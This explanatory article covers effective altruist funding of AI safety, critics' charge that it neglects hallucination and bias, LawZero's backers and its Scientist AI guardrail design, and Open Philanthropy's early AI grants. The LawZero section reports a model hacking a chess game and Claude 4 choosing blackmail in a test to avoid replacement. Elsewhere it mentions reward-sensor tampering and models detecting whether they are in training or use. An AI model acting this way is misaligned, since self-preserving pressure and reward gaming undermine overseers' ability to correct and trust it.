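# Effective altruist funding of AI safety and the charge that it neglects present-day harms

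## Effective altruism, AI safety and the charge of neglect

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011, whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where money and effort do the most good. Donors linked to EA have funded much of the independent research on AI safety, which studies how advanced AI systems could cause disasters through accidents, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent them. Critics say that this money, and the attention it brings, goes to speculative catastrophes instead of present-day harms from AI systems, such as false output, discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. The complaint came up again in press coverage of LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with money from EA-linked donors.

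### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

The philosopher William MacAskill helped found the effective altruism movement. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), he described it as an intellectual project, working out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and a practical one, acting on the answer. "Good" means, as a first approximation, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. The definition doesn't require people to give away a particular share of their income, and it doesn't list any causes. In practice, the causes have varied. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credits the movement with providing bednets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, keeping 360 million hens out of cages, and helping AI safety become a mainstream part of machine learning research.

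According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected by everyone else. A donor who follows that rule may think algorithmic discrimination is a serious wrong and still give nothing to fight it, because other people already do. The same introduction describes AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values, as a neglected cause. A few thousand researchers work on it, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who make AI more powerful. That comparison doesn't show whether alignment is more neglected than work on present-day harms.

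*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism, roughly, as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is more demanding. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill explains it as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. Someone who holds only the weaker view can divide a budget between the future and the present, but a strong longtermist needs a reason to fund anything whose effects will have faded in a century.

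An existential risk is a possible event that people with many different moral views can worry about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for events that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A dictatorship that could never be overthrown would therefore qualify, even if nobody died. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that public argument about AI is mostly about extinction.

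These ideas are quite distinct, though many of the same people hold all of them. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) pointed out that if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, people can object without any theory about the year 30,000. With about 7 billion people alive, he calculated, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through the best global health charities would cost about $30 million. A person who cares only about people now living should therefore be willing to pay up to $30 million for that reduction, though Alexander doubts that anyone can reliably calculate probabilities so small. People can also worry about AI without belonging to any movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 over fears about where AI was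 heading.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), a reply on the movement's forum, uses rough numbers to argue that concern for people alive today may not be enough to keep existential risk the top priority. If removing the first percentage point of existential risk costs $10 billion, it saves present lives about 20 times more cheaply than the top global health charities do. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would shrink the advantage to less than double. On these guesses, concern for the living is enough to make existential risk a serious candidate for funding, but keeping it at the top of the list as spending grows requires giving at least moderate weight to future people. MacAskill, answering Alexander, similarly argued that even if the two outlooks recommend the same projects for now, that agreement is fragile and could end as more money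 flows in. Because both outlooks can support the same grant, funding an AI safety group is poor evidence of the donor's philosophy.

### Present-day harms and the people who study them

Two present-day harms come up often in the dispute. One is hallucination, in which an AI model confidently states something that is false or has no basis in its sources. Courts see many hallucinations. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct after the court discovered that their brief cited legal authorities an AI system had made up, as Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026). The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, a local lawyer who said he had received the filing at the last minute, took responsibility for the errors and was not fined.

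Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes that disadvantage a group of people. In *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, General (2026) described a Stanford-led study of assessments from pymetrics, a hiring platform. Roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced if they had done so at the same rate as those from the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits had missed significant racial disparities because they looked at outcomes in aggregate, where a group's good results for one job can offset its bad results for another.

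Most researchers who work on such problems belong to the AI ethics community, which studies discrimination, labour, privacy and corporate power. AI safety developed separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and say that effective altruism heavily influenced its later course, while AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of technology. The two communities tend to diagnose the same failure differently. Where a safety researcher may see a system that was given the wrong objective, an ethics researcher may see one that reproduces an old injustice at scale.

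Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the safety and ethics camps are. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and found 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. They also found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp. The camps are less separate than that figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. A paper counted as "safety" may also deal with a more ordinary problem than catastrophe, such as a model that fails on unfamiliar data.

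Research on existential risk and research on present-day harms also overlap in subject matter. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI systems can raise the odds of a catastrophe without directly causing it, for example by feeding an arms race between states or by degrading the information that societies need to respond to a danger. If they are right, a grant for research on disinformation could be counted under either "existential risk" or "present-day harms", and any funding total for either category depends partly on who classifies the grants.

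### Chronology

- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, which soon turns to the dangers of machine intelligence.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk.
- 3 December 2011: Seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism choose its name, and with it the movement's.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears.
- 2015: Donors begin to make large grants for AI safety research.
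- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- June 2023: The journal *Nature* publishes an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday.
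- November 2023: The British government holds an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 2025: Bengio launches LawZero. In November, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 2025 and 2026: Funding for AI safety grows.

### Two meanings of neglect

Critics usually argue that effective altruist funding of AI safety diverts resources from present-day harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, take long-term risks seriously but complain that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources". They argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable redirects attention and resources from concrete harms. Roytburg and Miller summarise the wider argument as one about finite talent, funding and attention.

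The charge of neglect can mean two things. The first is that EA donors spend little on present-day harms. Anyone can check this against a list of their grants, and if it is true, the remaining dispute is the ethical one of whether they should have chosen differently. The second is that the spending and attention given to existential risk crowd out work on present-day harms, by leading other people to do less of it or by drawing away people and attention that would otherwise have gone to it. A list of grants cannot settle this second charge, because it is a causal claim.

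Donors can neglect a cause without crowding out its funding. Suppose EA donors give $100 million to AI safety in a year and nothing to groups that study bias, which raise $50 million elsewhere. The donors have neglected bias in the sense that they did not pay for work on it. Whether they also crowded it out depends on what the groups would have raised if the $100 million had never gone to AI safety. If they would have raised $60 million, crowding out cost them $10 million. If they would have raised $50 million, it cost them nothing. They could even have raised less, say $45 million, if some of the $50 million came from foundations that gave more to bias research because the talk of extinction alarmed them.

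We can't observe what would have happened without the $100 million, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, and simple trends are a poor basis for them. Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument premise by premise, asking whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present-day harms. They concluded that the claims are largely unsupported, while allowing that some distraction may occur. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute.) They make a good point that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than warnings about extinction are. But the same point weakens their own case, because they rely on signs that interest in current harms held steady or grew after 2023. ChatGPT would have increased that interest anyway, and it might have grown faster if people had talked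 less about extinction.

### Four channels and a test for each

Crowding out could work through money, skilled people, public attention or government agendas. We can infer little about the others from a finding about one of them.

Whether safety funding crowds out money for work on present-day harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. If a foundation moved its AI budget from work on discrimination to existential risk, that would be clear evidence of crowding out. So would a drop in income at AI ethics groups as safety money arrived, provided that similar charities outside AI saw no such drop. Evidence that safety donors would otherwise have paid for malaria nets or pandemic preparedness would count against crowding out, and this is plausible given the movement's other causes. Rising income at ethics groups also counts against it, but only weakly, for the reason just given.

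Skilled people are harder to track because careers have many causes. Work on present-day harms loses someone when a doctoral student who was about to study hiring algorithms takes a safety fellowship instead, but not when a physicist who would otherwise have joined a trading firm takes one. Career histories, or surveys of safety researchers about their next-best option, would be useful evidence, alongside data on vacancies that ethics groups could not fill. Roytburg and Miller's near-equal paper counts show that ethics research has not withered, but they cannot show what each researcher would otherwise have written.

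According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk lowers public concern about present-day harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, explains how this could happen. People and institutions have finite attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is true, but the attention might come out of time spent on sport or tax policy, and a frightening story about AI may make people more curious about its other effects. This is the only channel that researchers can test with a proper experiment. They can show randomly chosen people a warning about extinction, show others something neutral, and ask everybody how much they worry about bias or false output. Lower concern among those who read the warning would support the hypothesis, while equal or higher concern would count against it. However, such an experiment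 measures the effect of one article on one reader, so it would not detect an editor dropping a story about a hiring tool to make room for one about extinction.

Government agendas probably have the tightest limits of the four, since a legislature has only so many days and a ministry only so many staff who understand AI. Evidence of crowding out would be a specific bill, inquiry or enforcement team for present-day harms that officials dropped, delayed or understaffed, plus documents or testimony showing that existential risk took its place. Laws that address both present-day harms and existential risk would count against crowding out, more so if the same advocates pushed for both parts. A discrimination bill that failed because companies lobbied against it would support the charge only if the companies had used existential risk to help defeat it.

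## LawZero and the donors behind it

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal on 3 June 2025. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, to concentrate on the new laboratory. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, LawZero started with roughly $30 million and about 15 staff. Bengio told Axios that the money should cover about 18 months of basic research.

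Bengio's reasons were partly about existing systems. *Introducing LawZero* describes one AI model that hacked the computer when it was about to lose at chess, and another, Anthropic's Claude 4, that could choose to blackmail an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. Bengio blames how companies train AI. They first teach a system to imitate people, then reward it for answers people like, and he thinks both steps can give it unintended goals. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own.

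The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* listed five backers and said that many were part of the effective altruism movement, which critics say overlooks more immediate problems like hallucinations and bias. The article cited a Financial Times interview for Bengio's doubts that companies such as OpenAI will keep to their original missions, but it gave no source for the remark about the donors and didn't name the critics or say which donors it meant. Fortune (2025), which also quoted the Financial Times interview, just called the backers "various philanthropic donors".

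### Which of the donors are effective altruists?

In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) thanked "major institutions and individuals", including the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The announcement gave no amounts, and its use of "including" means the list may be incomplete.

Whether a donor is an effective altruist is easier to judge from how it describes itself, how it chooses causes and what it has funded. Worrying about the long term or wanting evidence that a grant does good can't be enough, because AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* endorses both ideas, and AlgorithmWatch is one of the movement's critics.

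Open Philanthropy is the easiest of the donors to connect with effective altruism. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, and has looked for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, nearly the same criteria that effective altruists use. Its grants have gone to malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, AI safety and organisations that promote effective altruism.

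Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is harder to classify. He has given to many of the same AI safety groups as Open Philanthropy, and people in the movement treat him as an ally. But his giving centres on existential risk, above all from AI, and a donor who settled on one danger long ago fits MacAskill's definition only loosely. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, is similar. It describes its mission as steering powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it has worked on nuclear weapons as well as AI. Fortune (2026) called the institute and Open Philanthropy (by then Coefficient Giving) "existential-risk funders". That label suits the institute and Tallinn better than "effective altruist", because it describes what they fund and requires no guess about their philosophy.

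Schmidt Sciences, one of LawZero's backers, doesn't fit the effective altruist label. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) identified it as one of the philanthropic organisations of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It funds astrophysics, climate research and biology alongside AI. Those grants suggest a general interest in science, and an effective altruist would be unlikely to make telescopes a top priority.

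The Silicon Valley Community Foundation may not be the real donor, because it hosts donor-advised funds. Typically, a donor pays money into an account at the foundation, which then legally owns it, and the donor usually takes the tax deduction immediately. Months or years later, the donor recommends a grant. The foundation approves it and sends the payment, and the recipient can thank the foundation without naming the donor. The money for LawZero could have come from a committed effective altruist, someone with no ties to effective altruism, or another donor on the list, since Open Philanthropy has made some of its own grants through a fund at this foundation.

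One of the five is clearly an EA donor, two are existential-risk donors with close ties to the movement, one is a general science funder and one is unknown. "Many" is a fair description only if it includes the movement's allies. Nobody outside LawZero can work out what share of the $30 million came from EA donors, because the individual amounts are not public.

### The money since the launch

On 25 August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, which took the total raised above $35 million. LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The foundation is best known for its work on global health, which many effective altruists also support, but it was funding that work years before the effective altruism movement had a name.

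In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, The Logic reported. The same month, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By July, LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026). On 16 September, the two governments committed "up to" C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

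C$300 million is about US$218 million at a rate of 73 US cents per Canadian dollar. Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025) used about that rate in December 2025, when it converted C$92 million to US$66.8 million, though the rate will have moved a little by September. With the US$35 million already raised, the total is about US$253 million.

| Date | Source | Amount in US dollars | Share of total |
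|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch donors | about $30 million | 12% |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation and any other new donors | more than $5 million | 2% |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | up to $218 million | 86% |

If the governments pay only half of the maximum, the launch donors' share rises to about 21%. Either way, the donors The Decoder had in mind would account for a small minority of LawZero's funding.

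The early donors' influence may be larger than their share of LawZero's funding, because they paid for its first year and governments could then judge an organisation with staff, papers and a plan. But Bengio is the most-cited computer scientist in the world, and he might well have raised the $30 million elsewhere.

The governments' funding is industrial policy as much as concern about extinction. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Solomon on strengthening Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and for computing infrastructure with two Canadian data centre companies. This fits poorly with LawZero's explanation that it became a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". For anyone worried about who sets the laboratory's priorities, the two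 governments now deserve more attention than effective altruists do.

### How Scientist AI would work

Before LawZero existed, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a system with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. In LawZero's white paper of February 2026, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the two interacting parts a generator and an estimator.

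LawZero wants to begin by rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. People wrote most of the text on the internet for all sorts of purposes, and a model that learns to continue it picks up their errors and aims along with their knowledge. Under LawZero's approach, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The white paper calls this contextualization. Only a few kinds of statement, such as direct measurements, completed computations, and proofs, would count as established. Everything else would be recorded as something someone said, and the system would have to infer whether it was true.

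LawZero then trains the estimator to assign probabilities to statements. Each probability should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is an initial judgement of the statement's plausibility updated on all the evidence. If the estimator is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a 70% probability will turn out to be true. LawZero scores it only on how well it accounts for a fixed body of data, never on what happens in the world after it answers. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing answers can learn to flatter, but this training would give the estimator no such incentive to influence people.

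A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Predicting that a candidate will win may help the candidate win, so an estimator could become more accurate by influencing events. To address this, LawZero proposes asking hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely an event would be if the system announced a particular estimate. The white paper acknowledges that ensuring the answers are accurate is still an open problem.

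The estimator can't come up with ideas on its own, so the generator proposes hypotheses and chains of reasoning, and the estimator estimates how likely each one is. LawZero doesn't need to trust the generator very much, because a sufficiently neutral estimator will give a misleading or self-serving argument a low probability.

The last piece is the guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, the estimator works out the probability that the action will cause harm, and ordinary software blocks it if that probability is too high.

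Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI agent at a company wants to delete a folder of old customer files to free up space. The generator proposes two possibilities: the folder is a duplicate, or it is the only copy. The estimator gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. It also estimates that deletion would cause serious harm with probability 0.1% if the folder is a duplicate and 50% if it is the only copy. The overall probability of harm is

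$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0509,$$

or about 5%. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. Suppose the agent then compares the folder with a backup and the two match. The estimator might cut the probability that the folder is the only copy to 0.1%. The probability of harm falls to about 0.15%, and the deletion can go ahead.

The estimator could also answer the question about harm directly, without splitting it into cases. If its direct answer were 0.5%, the guardrail would allow a deletion that it would block based on the longer calculation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that such a predictor's answers depend on how the question is split, and that LawZero's training objective penalises such inconsistencies.

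A newer version of the guardrail, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also takes account of the harm that may follow from doing nothing. Suppose that leaving the folder alone carries a 1% risk, because the disk may fill up and crash the system. The odds of harm are then about 0.010 without the deletion and 0.054 with it, which is roughly five times higher. A company that would accept a doubling of the odds would still block this deletion. (The paper works with logarithms of the odds, which gives the same verdicts.)

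Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator. To let something seriously harmful past the guardrail, an estimator would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the possible estimators, and nothing in the training directly favours them. The result depends on the assumptions holding, and some of the system remains to be built. For example, the paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

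### Does the research overlook hallucination?

LawZero's central aim, honest AI, is directly relevant to hallucination. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". An honest system in his sense would indicate when it is uncertain, and most of the design serves that aim in some way. The white paper gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim. A contextualized model would learn something about the people who make the claim, without necessarily treating it as true.

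Scientist AI's generator might still make up a plausible court case, like the invented authorities the Delaware lawyers cited. The estimator would then have to judge whether the case exists, and a low probability would be a warning to leave it out. Alternatively, the system could decline to answer. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the intended result as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

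The 2026 paper defines "honest" as calibrated, fair and free of ulterior motives, and says that an honest predictor can still make mistakes because of poor data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power. Suppose a brief has twelve citations, and the estimator correctly rates each as 95% likely to be real. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is fake is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. The lawyer still has to look up every citation, but is more likely to realize this after seeing the 95% ratings than after reading a chatbot's confident answer.

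LawZero also has a commercial reason to work on this. Its immediate goal is a tool to attach to other companies' models, and Patriquin notes that hallucinations are already an insurance liability for the corporations that might buy it. I expect those customers to care at least as much about false output as about an AI takeover.

### Does it overlook bias?

The critics have a much better case on bias. LawZero's launch announcement lists algorithmic bias first among the known dangers that its work should help to reduce, and Bengio's post does so in almost the same words, but there is little follow-up. The white paper mentions in passing that AI systems can "entrench existing biases under the guise of statistical objectivity". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account of the safety case, says that the system should learn from human text without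 absorbing people's biases "as if they were established facts".

That last idea could help with some kinds of bias. If thousands of people have written online that women make poor engineers, a contextualized data set would record that they wrote it, and the estimator could still rate the claim as false. A chatbot built this way might repeat fewer stereotypes.

The guardrail would do less to prevent discrimination by a hiring tool. Suppose an employer asks which applicants its managers would rate highly, and the managers have always marked down people from one group. An accurate estimator will predict that they will do so again, and an employer who hires on that prediction will discriminate. To prevent that, someone has to ask a different question or specify that the guardrail should count discrimination as a harm.

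Even then, the guardrail might miss disparities like those in the pymetrics study, which show up only across many applications. If it examines one decision at a time, it may find nothing alarming in any single rejection. The formal safety argument doesn't cover this problem either, because it concerns coordinated deception and explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment. For example, a lender might consider 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods and reject anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 50%. In the first neighbourhood, 50 applicants have an estimated probability of 60% and the other 50 have 20%. In the second, 20 applicants have 60% and the other 80 have 20%. All of these estimates are exactly right. In the first neighbourhood, 60 people would have repaid, and the lender rejects 20 of them, or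 33%. In the second, 72 would have repaid, and the lender rejects 8, or 11%. Even with correct estimates, a reliable borrower is three times as likely to be rejected in the first neighbourhood. People disagree about whether such a lender is acting unfairly, and better probabilities won't settle the disagreement.

None of this means that LawZero took anything away from research on bias. Like most laboratories, it specialises, and it works on a different problem. But by mentioning algorithmic bias in its launch announcement, LawZero promised more than its research has so far attempted.

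### Results so far

The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's research page features one experimental paper, and it doesn't test Scientist AI. The researchers took existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and either blanked out some of their internal activity or added random noise to it while the models processed a particular sentence. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about which sentence had been affected. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. After seeing some examples, they could also learn to tell the two methods apart. This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out activity during training and add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to work out which situation it is in. The paper doesn't directly address hallucination or bias.

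According to the white paper, LawZero is testing each component of Scientist AI at increasing scales, and the 2026 safety case proposes experiments to check its assumptions. A comparison with ordinary models on false output would be a useful early result, since that is the present-day harm the design is most clearly meant to reduce.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports that critics of the project also worry that the approach may prove less sound in practice than in theory. They say the leading companies' models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. More public money for computing should help with the cost, but LawZero will still have to catch up with companies spending far more.

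## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the LawZero backer with the clearest ties to effective altruism, began as a project inside GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007 to find the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In 2011 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures. With their support, GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs that September to look for projects that lacked strong evidence but could do a lot of good if they worked. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organisation in 2017, as Gleiberman recounts in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023).

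Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it was advising more donors. By then it had directed over $4 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. Money from other donors passed $100 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI started small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* was a "shallow overview" of a topic the staff had not examined before, and it included a warning that they had not vetted the overview to their usual standard. Open Philanthropy dates its first report on the subject to 2015. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority that year and would take more of the senior staff's time than any other cause.

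### Drift, or the plan all along?

Many journalists and academics have described the movement's turn to AI as a drift. In Gleiberman's summary of this account, frugal people who bought bednets for poor families took their reasoning to an extreme, came across Nick Bostrom's arguments about extinction, and then received large sums from Silicon Valley. Quillette's essay *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) gives a similar account and urges the movement to rediscover humanism.

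Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, thinks this history is wrong. She spent four years reading the movement's public forums and websites, and based her paper on 4,836 documents. Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Bostrom helped create the group's first logo. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and that arguments about existential risk often persuaded them later. Gleiberman concludes that the movement had a public side, focused on poverty, and a core, focused on AI and other existential risks, and that the public side recruited people for the core.

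Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* draws on Gleiberman's work to accuse the movement of deceiving its donors and recruits, but she doesn't doubt that the people involved sincerely want to do good. Much of her evidence also comes from posts that were public at the time, which weakens the charge of deception, though few donors to a malaria charity would have looked for them.

Her evidence is strongest for the philosophers who started the Oxford groups and weaker for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do much about it. Even after he changed his mind, his organisation was cautious. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, despite "strong reservations"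 about the research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. So the ideas were in the movement from the beginning, but the large grants came only once the people who controlled the money thought it could achieve something.

In both accounts, global poverty was the cause that stood to lose funding. Neither describes a donor who stopped funding research on algorithmic discrimination.

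### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy applied its usual three criteria to AI. Neglectedness is one of them because early money tends to have more effect per dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that spends $1 billion.

Karnofsky based his case for importance on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He expected AI to be good for the world overall, but saw a risk that someone might misuse such a powerful technology, or that a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a global catastrophe. He thought such an accident was fairly unlikely, but that the stakes were high enough to make the risk important anyway.

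On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working to reduce these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. He knew of only one other large private funder, Elon Musk, who had paid for most of a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute before turning to OpenAI.

His main worry had been tractability. If transformative AI was a century away, it might work so differently from the AI of 2016 that research done at the time would be useless. He became more optimistic partly because he now thought it might come sooner, and partly because researchers had described problems they could already work on. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that measures the reward. Money could also help build a research field, which takes decades anyway. Some people in the movement are still unconvinced. A commenter on *The AI people have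 been right a lot* wrote that there was no clear evidence that the AI safety movement had improved the trajectory of AI.

In the 2016 post, Karnofsky also explained why the funder tentatively gave lower priority to the possibility that automation would worsen inequality and cost people their jobs. He thought these problems would probably develop gradually, were less likely to become a global catastrophe, and were somewhat less neglected. The same reasoning would count against a grant for research on biased hiring tools. His reasoning supports the charge that EA donors spend little on present-day harms and shows that the choice was deliberate.

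### A one-in-a-million chance

Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the number of lives it saves in expectation is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000.$$

This is an average. The project will almost certainly save nobody, and there is a tiny chance that it saves everybody.

The calculation is the same as Scott Alexander's, but with a larger population, and it leaves out future generations. Counting one later generation of the same size would double the figure, and a longtermist would count many more.

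To decide whether 8,000 lives is a good return, the donor needs to know what saving a life costs elsewhere. Coefficient Giving says in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and that this had saved over 100,000 lives, based on GiveWell's estimates. That is roughly $10,000 per life, though Alexander's figures imply a bit over $4,000, and some of the $1 billion went to programmes with other benefits. At $10,000 each, saving 8,000 lives through global health costs $80 million, so the AI project is the better buy if it costs less than that.

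But the answer depends almost entirely on the one in a million. Here is what an $80 million project achieves under different assumptions:

| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $1 million |

All three rows are easy to defend. If we take Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and assume, purely for illustration, a 1% chance that it then kills everyone and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the project prevents this, the project has a one in a million chance of saving everyone. Someone who thinks the two assumed chances should each be ten times lower ends up in the bottom row, where the project is 100 times worse than global health, while someone who thinks they should each be ten times higher ends up in the top row, where it is 100 times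 better.

No experiment can settle this disagreement, because nobody can run a randomised trial on extinction. By contrast, one of GiveWell's recommended programmes gives the antibiotic azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso, and a large randomised trial of mass azithromycin treatment found that it cut child mortality by roughly 14%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety*, a series of essays, that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy and that putting numbers on speculation makes it look respectable.

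Open Philanthropy tried to make its guesses open to criticism. From 2019 it employed a team to investigate the beliefs behind its AI grants, which one early summary gave as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says the team wanted a thoughtful reader to be able to follow the reasoning and point out mistakes, even without trusting the staff. GiveWell's public reports on bednets were the model. The team's long reports make it easier to see which assumptions matter, though they can't supply the missing measurement.

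Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for lives saved per dollar, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A funder who supported only work with a measurable effect would also have to give up most policy research and campaigning, including a lot of work on algorithmic bias. But researchers can at least document the bias itself, as they did with the pymetrics assessments, even when they can't measure how much a particular grant will reduce it.

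A project could also raise the risk of extinction, making the expected number of lives saved negative. Critics have said this about Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant.

### OpenAI, Georgetown and Resolution

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy received no shares in return. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and most of its work was on making AI more capable. Karnofsky joined its board, where he and one other member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

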